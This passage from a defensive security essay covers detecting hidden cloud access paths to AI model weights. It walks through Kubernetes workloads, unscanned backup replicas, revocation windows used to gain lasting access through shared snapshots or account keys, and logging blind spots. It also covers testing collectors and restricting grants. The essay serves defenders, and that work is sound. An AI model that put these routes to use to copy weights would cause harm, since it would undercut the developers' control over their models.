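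Suppose the data engineer from the earlier Kubernetes example can also start workloads in the namespace where training jobs run. Those jobs mount the shared file system to save checkpoints, and the namespace allows her workloads to mount it too.

AWSHound records that the engineer can enter the cluster. AWSHound has no nodes for the namespace, the workloads or the file system, so the path it maps for her ends at the cluster. She has no permission on the weights bucket or its key, so a direct query for principals who have such permission would correctly leave her out.

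A search for people with AWS permission to run commands on the servers that mount the file system doesn't find her either. She doesn't need that permission, because Kubernetes chooses a server for her workload and starts it there.

Whether she can open the checkpoints depends on the file permissions and on which user the cluster lets her workload run as. Encryption at rest probably won't stop her, since a file system normally decrypts data for any machine that has mounted it. To find out whether she has access, the defender needs the cluster's storage volumes, the namespaces that can use them, the people who can start workloads in those namespaces, and the permissions on the checkpoint directories. The first three come from the Kubernetes API and the last from the file system.

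### A replica in an account the collector never entered

The example company opened a fourth AWS account for backups. A replication rule on the weights bucket copies every new file to a bucket in that account. The operator gives AWSHound a list of accounts, but nobody has added the backup account.

The graph shows a well-protected weights bucket, with the release role as its only reader. SpecterOps doesn't list replication rules among the data AWSHound collects, so the graph contains neither the replica nor any sign that one exists.

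The backup bucket has its own policy, which anyone with administrator access to the backup account can change. If the replication rule encrypts the copies with a key in that account, its administrators also control decryption. Removing the release role's access to the original would not affect their access to the copies. Grzelak points out that the backup account also owns the copies if the backup bucket uses S3's default ownership setting.

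RAND describes the same weakness at Uber, which kept backups of a user database in a less secure environment outside production, and attackers got into that environment. The example company could find the destination of its copies by reading the replication rule on the weights bucket, and could see who can use that destination by collecting from the backup account. If the destination belonged to a partner, the company could read only its own side of the replication setup.

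### How much can someone copy in a brief window?

Gaps that last only seconds look harmless next to these four. Copying S bytes over a connection that carries r bits per second takes

t = 8S / r

RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models were already 1 TB or larger. At 10 Gb/s, copying 1 TB takes 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. According to Sonrai Security, AWS takes a few seconds to enforce permission changes. If the delay is four seconds, someone who has just lost access can copy another 5 GB, or 0.5% of a 1 TB model.

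| Time access remains | Data copied at 10 Gb/s | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 GB | 0.5% |
| 10 minutes, Microsoft's limit for most Azure role assignments | 750 GB | 75% |
| 1 hour, a typical temporary grant | 4.5 TB | All of it |
| 12 hours, the longest AWS role session | 54 TB | All of it |

So the argument that brief gaps are harmless holds for AWS's usual delay but fails for Azure's longer ones. It also depends on the model's size. If each weight takes 16 bits, a 4-bit version of the model is 250 GB and takes 200 seconds to copy. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the stored files. On that assumption, 100 GB is enough, and copying it takes 80 seconds. The 5 GB copied in four seconds is 5% of that. A faster connection would proportionally increase the share copied in any gap.

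A stronger objection is that an attacker doesn't have to copy the weights during the window, because they can use it to obtain access that lasts. When an outside account copies a shared snapshot, AWS moves the data, and the copy survives after the owner ends the sharing. Someone who obtains an Azure account key can use it long after losing the role that let them fetch it. The attacker then needs the provider to accept just one request in those four seconds, so connection speed doesn't matter.

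Four more seconds of access add almost nothing for an employee who leaves on good terms, because they could have made the same request at any time in the previous year. The delay is much more serious when a company removes access because an intruder has taken over an account. The intruder may be trying to secure lasting access at that moment, and the company may believe it has already shut them out.

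The next sweep can find some kinds of lasting access, such as a new grant or a changed bucket policy, but not a copied key or a snapshot in someone else's account. After an incident, the defender therefore has to search the logs up to the end of the longest plausible delay. A brief gap is still a minor direct route to the weights, but it can create a gap that ranks near the top.

### What can stop someone from using a hidden path

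A path can exist but be blocked by another control. Encryption is the most reliable barrier when the key has its own policy and few people can use it, as with the weights bucket or an encrypted snapshot. It adds little protection when the service decrypts data for anyone it grants access, as in the Azure and file-system cases.

Network rules protect some stores better than others. A firewall on the evaluation account could block the analyst's request, even with a valid key, because the request would come from outside the permitted address range. A similar rule wouldn't stop the engineer's workload, which runs inside the cluster's network. It also wouldn't stop an outside account from copying a shared snapshot, since the data doesn't pass through the company's network.

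Developers can also limit how fast data leaves, which gives people more time to respond. In 2025, Anthropic called its controls on outbound bandwidth "preliminary" and expected the limits to eventually make it very difficult to take weights undetected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights in that incident, but at 10 Gb/s, someone could copy 6.75 TB in 90 minutes.

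RAND's study gives examples of much tighter limits. A server that may send out only 400 KB an hour would need about 285 years to release 1 TB. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 1 TB in 20 months, or a 250 GB version in five months. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would work without much inconvenience, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

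An outbound limit covers only the environment where the company applies it. In the example estate, a limit on the training cluster would slow down the data engineer, but it wouldn't affect the snapshot, the Azure copy or the replica, because data from all three would leave from somewhere else.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built specifically for running models, divided into partitions connected by devices that let data flow in only one direction. An extra cloud permission would be much less useful to a thief inside such a facility. RAND acknowledges that the limited connectivity and fixed software make the design unsuitable for general use. The design also wouldn't protect a checkpoint left behind in a training account.

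### Has a gap like this led to a theft?

None of the leaks RAND cites is confirmed to have used a path hidden from the company, though its list ends in 2024. RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irretrievably and thought a second might also count. The two were a Meta language model, which leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model, whose leak the company confirmed in early 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a hidden path.

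The Microsoft link that Wiz found in 2023 is a closer example, but RAND's account of what it exposed doesn't mention the weights of a leading model. The case shows that an AI team can leave this kind of gap open without noticing, though a theft would be stronger evidence.

The lack of a known theft is not very reassuring either, because a company that can't see a path may not be monitoring it, and a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. Better reporting would help. Anthropic (2026) has proposed rules for advanced AI that count unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If investigators also published how each thief got access, defenders could check a ranking like the one above against real cases.

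## Testing a collector's coverage and removing grants it cannot read

A defender can find gaps in a particular graph by planting known grants and checking that they appear, or by comparing the graph with access logs or a second collector's graph. Each method finds gaps that the others miss, but none can prove that no gaps remain. If a collector has trouble reading a kind of grant, the company can forbid that kind, at least on the stores that hold weights.

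### Planting known grants

To run a seeded test, the defender creates a test account with a worthless file in each kind of store and adds one grant of each kind for a test role. The defender then runs the collector and counts how many of the grants appear as edges. Grzelak's sandbox was a similar test for AWS's own read commands, and Bishop Fox's was one for privilege escalations.

Before the sweep, the defender should fetch the file as the test role to check that each grant works. If a grant gives no access, a missing edge is correct. AWS accepts some grants that do nothing. For example, Grzelak found that a backup vault's policy can name an account outside the company's organization, although AWS will never copy a backup to that account. The test should include a few grants like this, for which the collector should draw no edge.

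| Planted grant | Correct result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| KMS grant, with the key policy unchanged | Edge to the key | The collector doesn't request grants |
| KMS grant on a key that already has 100 | Edge to the key | It reads only the first page |
| Account number on a snapshot's sharing list | Snapshot node, with an edge from the account | It doesn't request snapshots |
| Permission in an access point's policy | Edge to the bucket | It reads only the bucket policy |
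| Data Lake access-list entry, with no role | Edge to the file | It doesn't read the data plane |
| Azure role that the principal could activate | Edge marked as eligible | It reads only active assignments |
| Kubernetes permission to start workloads | Edge to the workload's cloud role | It doesn't connect to the cluster |
| Read permission that a boundary blocks | No edge | It ignores permissions boundaries |

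If 14 of 20 working grants appear in the collector's graph, the collector covers 70% of the kinds tested, but it may cover a very different share of the company's grants. For example, a collector that fails only on KMS grants could still miss most of the access to a heavily shared key. The list of failures is therefore more useful than the score. The defender should also run a path search for each grant, because a search can ignore an edge that the graph contains.

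The collector usually has every permission it needs in a test account, so this test checks its code but not whether it can read every production account. To check that, the company can keep a planted grant on a worthless file in each production account and subscription. If the grant is missing from a sweep, the collector probably didn't read that account. This doesn't help with accounts the company has forgotten, since nobody will have planted a grant there.

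The defender should repeat the test when the collector or the cloud services change. For example, according to Grzelak, AWS added a new way to write policies on Lambda functions in August 2026.

### Comparing the graph with access logs

A seeded test covers only the kinds of grant that the defender thought to plant. Logs can reveal others. Let L be the set of principal-and-store pairs for which the log shows a successful read, and G the set of pairs with a read edge in the graph. The defender then investigates the difference:

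L − G

A pair in this set may have a harmless explanation, such as a grant that ended before the sweep. If not, the collector missed a grant or evaluated one incorrectly.

A read that matches an edge doesn't prove the graph is complete, because the principal in the log may not be the person who got the data. When Grzelak read a file through Lake Formation from an outside account, his own account's log showed AWS assuming the role he had registered. That role rightly had access to the bucket, so comparing reads with edges would have shown no mismatch. Presigned links cause the same problem because the log lists the signer, not the person who used the link.

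Finding no unexplained reads is weak evidence, because people may not have used the grants that the graph lacks. If someone uses a grant at random times, λ times a year on average, the chance that a log covering T years contains no use of it is:

P(no use) = e^(−λT)

A 90-day log has about a 78% chance of missing a grant that is used about once a year. A grant that nobody uses will never appear, however long the company keeps its logs.

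The log may also be empty because nobody turned it on. All three large providers leave most logging of data reads off by default.

| Provider | Default | What the defender has to turn on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail keeps 90 days of bucket-level calls, but no object reads | Data events, at extra cost |
| Azure | Azure doesn't store logs of blob requests | A diagnostic setting that sends the logs somewhere |
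| Google Cloud | No Data Access logs, except for some BigQuery services | Data Access logs for Cloud Storage |

AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* documents the defaults. AWS's *Logging data events* lists reads from buckets, access points and snapshots as separate event types, so a company that logs only bucket objects has no record of someone reading a snapshot directly. CloudTrail also can't record reads from the training cluster's file system, because a program that reads a mounted file makes no AWS API call.

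Azure's logs are the most useful for this comparison. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* says Azure doesn't keep them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. They then include anonymous requests and requests made with signed links, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs*. Each entry also records the authentication type, so the defender can separate reads made with a link from reads by signed-in principals, which should match a role or an access list.

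Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* notes that customers can exempt particular principals from logging. The exemptions are in the project's IAM policy, so a collector that reads the policy can report them. *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* says that Data Access logs, even when turned on, leave out access to public objects and hide the user's email and network address for some browser downloads. A separate set of usage logs covers all requests to a bucket, but the customer has to turn those on too.

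### Estimating what two collectors both missed

Running a second collector shows the defender grants that the first one missed. The defender can also use the overlap between the two to estimate how many grants both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose one collector finds n₁ grants, another finds n₂, and m grants appear in both outputs. If the collectors find grants independently, the share of the second collector's grants that the first also found, m/n₂, should be about the same as the share of all grants that the first found, n₁/N. Solving for the total gives:

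N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one collector finds 80 grants, the other finds 70, and 56 are in both sets, the estimated total N is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. Together the collectors find 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different grants, which leaves an estimated total of about six that neither found.

Collectors for the same cloud are rarely independent, though. They call the same APIs, and their developers use the same published lists of escalations. If the company also has 20 KMS grants and neither collector requests grants, none of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still 100 when the true total is 120.

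The estimate can be too low even if both collectors are able to find every grant. Suppose each collector has a 90% chance of finding each of 60 easy grants and a 20% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. On average, each finds 62 grants, with about 50 found by both, so the estimate is about 77 instead of 100. The same grants are easy for both collectors, which increases the overlap and makes each collector look more thorough than it is.

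If the two outputs are identical, the formula gives N = n₁, which implies that nothing is missing. SpecterOps' two AzureHound runs would have produced this result, even though neither run could read hidden group memberships.

The estimate can also be too high if the collectors specialize. If one reads mostly identity policies and the other mostly resource-based policies, they might find 80 and 70 grants with only 10 in common, and the formula would give 560. False edges also raise the estimate, because they usually add to one collector's count but not to the overlap.

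The defender should therefore investigate if the formula estimates that many grants are missing from both outputs, but a low estimate doesn't mean that few are missing. The 24 grants that only the first collector found and the 14 that only the second found are more useful, because the defender can check why the other collector missed each one.

### IAM Access Analyzer as a second source

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer suits this comparison because AWS developed it separately from the open-source collectors. It translates policies into logical statements and uses a solver to determine who has access under them. When the solver can't settle a case, AWS prefers to report access that may not exist, which is useful to a defender looking for missing edges.

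Access Analyzer's external analysis is free and reports access from outside a zone of trust, which is either one account or the whole organization. If the zone is the organization, the analysis won't report that a role in the training account can read the weights bucket, because the training and weights accounts are both inside the zone. It would report that access if the zone were the weights account alone.

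The internal analysis, which costs extra for each resource, lists the company's own users and roles that can access selected resources. It accounts for SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries. The external analysis supports 15 resource types, and the internal analysis supports six.

| Weight store or key | External | Internal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 bucket | Yes | Yes | Policies on access points in other accounts |
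| KMS key, including grants | Yes | No | Keys whose policies don't let it read them |
| Disk snapshot | Yes | No | Copies that others have already made |
| ECR repository | Yes | No | Possibly the registry policy, which AWS's description doesn't mention |
| EFS file system | Yes | No | Permissions on individual files |
| Machine image | No | No | Everything |

In the example estate, Access Analyzer would find the testing firm's KMS grant and the firm's place on the snapshot's sharing list, both of which AWSHound misses. Access Analyzer wouldn't find the data engineer's route through Kubernetes, and it doesn't cover Azure.

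If a key's policy doesn't let Access Analyzer read the key, AWS reports an error for that key instead of leaving it out. To fix this, AWS supplies a policy statement that lets Access Analyzer read the key's policy and grants but not decrypt with the key.

Internal and external findings for the same zone can miss some access to a weights bucket, although AWS says that together they give a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource. AWS's list of exclusions includes access by AWS services, and an analysis of policies can't identify who holds a presigned link. Internal analysis also doesn't work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles, and it returns an error for any resource that more than 3,000 principals can access.

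Access Analyzer works in one Region at a time, so the defender has to turn it on in each. Its results also lag behind changes:

| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| New or changed resource-based policy | About 30 minutes |
| Account-wide block on public access, or a multi-Region access point | Up to 6 hours |
| RCP, or a change missed because of a log delivery problem | Up to 24 hours |
| Anything in the internal analysis | Up to 24 hours between scans |

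The first scan needs particular care. Grzelak turned on an analyzer in his sandbox and compared the number of findings over time with the final number:

| Minutes after creation | Share of eventual findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 35% |
| 20 | 100% |

The analyzer's status was "active" throughout, and no field showed whether the scan had finished. The number of findings barely changed between the sixth and tenth minutes, so someone who waited for it to settle could have stopped with only a quarter of them. This was one test in one account, and a larger company's first scan may take longer. It is safer to wait a day and check that the number hasn't changed.

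To match findings with edges, the defender also needs each finding's principal. AWS's newer request for listing findings omits the principal, so Grzelak would have needed 616 calls to get the principals for his 615 findings. An older request includes the principal but works only for external access.

### Forbidding grants that are hard to read

A company can choose settings that disable some grants, so it doesn't have to search for them. For example, it can turn off ACLs for the weights bucket and check that one setting instead of reading the ACL on every file.

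| Restriction | What it rules out | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable shared keys on the Azure storage account | Account keys and links signed with them | Applications that use a key have to switch to an identity | User delegation links and Data Lake access lists |
| Turn off ACLs on the bucket | Bucket and object ACLs | Programs that set ACLs stop working until someone changes them | Bucket policies, access points and S3 Access Grants |
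| Name the key's users in its policy, without delegating to the account | Decryption rights given through identity policies | Each new user needs a policy change, and a mistake can lock out the administrators | KMS grants, and anyone who can act as a named user |
| Let only AWS services create grants on the key | New grants that people make by hand | Staff lose a quick way to give temporary access | Existing grants, and those that AWS services create |
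| Use an RCP to deny principals outside the organization | Direct outside access to buckets and keys | Partners and some AWS services need exceptions | Insiders, the management account, and services that RCPs don't cover |
| Use an SCP to stop staff from changing snapshot and image sharing | New shares | Approved sharing needs an exempt role | Existing shares, copies, and principals in the management account |

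The RCP is especially useful because it can block grants that nobody has found. If the example company used it to deny outside principals the use of its keys, the testing firm's old KMS grant would stop working even if the defender never listed the grants on the weights key. The firm also couldn't decrypt a shared snapshot encrypted with one of those keys. Existing partners would lose access too, so the company has to find the ones it still needs before turning on the RCP.

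An RCP that checks for outside principals can't stop an outsider whose request AWS attributes to one of the company's own roles. This happens with Lake Formation, presigned links and GitHub jobs that assume the build role, so the defender still has to check for all three.

Resource Access Manager (RAM) needs a separate check because new shares can include accounts outside the organization by default. When Grzelak put a policy on a build project, RAM created a matching share that also allowed outside accounts, although nobody had chosen that setting. An SCP can stop staff from creating such shares, but the defender should still list the ones that already exist.

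Each of these restrictions works only until somebody removes it. Someone with the Contributor role on the evaluation storage account could turn shared keys back on and then fetch one. The graph should keep a path to the weights from everyone who can do this, marked as requiring a change to the setting. Disabling the keys is still worthwhile because existing copies of the keys and links signed with them stop working, and the defender can set an alert for anyone who turns the keys back on.

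For a few weight stores, these restrictions are probably a better use of time than trying to make a collector read everything. Applying them across the company would break more applications and require more exceptions. Even on the weight stores, the approved way of working has to be convenient enough that researchers don't copy weights somewhere with fewer restrictions.

### What to include in a coverage statement

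Someone who receives a graph needs to know what the collector didn't read. A coverage statement lists this alongside the graph. Plerion publishes a similar statement for its product, listing the resource types and sharing mechanisms it evaluates.

Another page of Plerion's documentation says that the feature it describes doesn't support object-level permissions in S3, such as the one for fetching a file. Downloading weights from a bucket requires that permission, so a reader who missed the note could take a lack of results to mean there is no access.

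A vendor's page describes what its product can read, whereas a coverage statement should describe what happened in a particular sweep. For the example estate, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and time | Collector version; first read at 02:00, last at 03:10 |
| Accounts and Regions | Four AWS accounts and two Azure subscriptions, checked against the bills; all Regions in use |
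| Weight stores | Bucket, replica, shared file system, two snapshots and an Azure container; the file system, the snapshots and the container have no nodes |
| Grants read | Identity, bucket and key policies; KMS grants; snapshot sharing lists |
| Grants ruled out by a setting | Object ACLs and Azure shared keys; settings checked at 02:05 |
| Grants not read | Kubernetes roles, file permissions, and policies on partners' access points |
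| Failed reads | Grants on 2 of 310 keys, because of throttling |
| Evaluation choices | Keeps allows with unknown conditions; treats unread key policies as open; lists the edges that path search ignores |
| Tests | 14 of 20 planted grants found, with the six failures listed; object-read logs on since June, with no unexplained reads |
| Expiry | The next sweep, or earlier if the company adds an account or a weight store |

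The collector can fill in some of these entries automatically, including the times, the accounts and the failed reads. The list of weight stores has to come from the people who train, evaluate and release the models, and the statement should name whoever supplied it.
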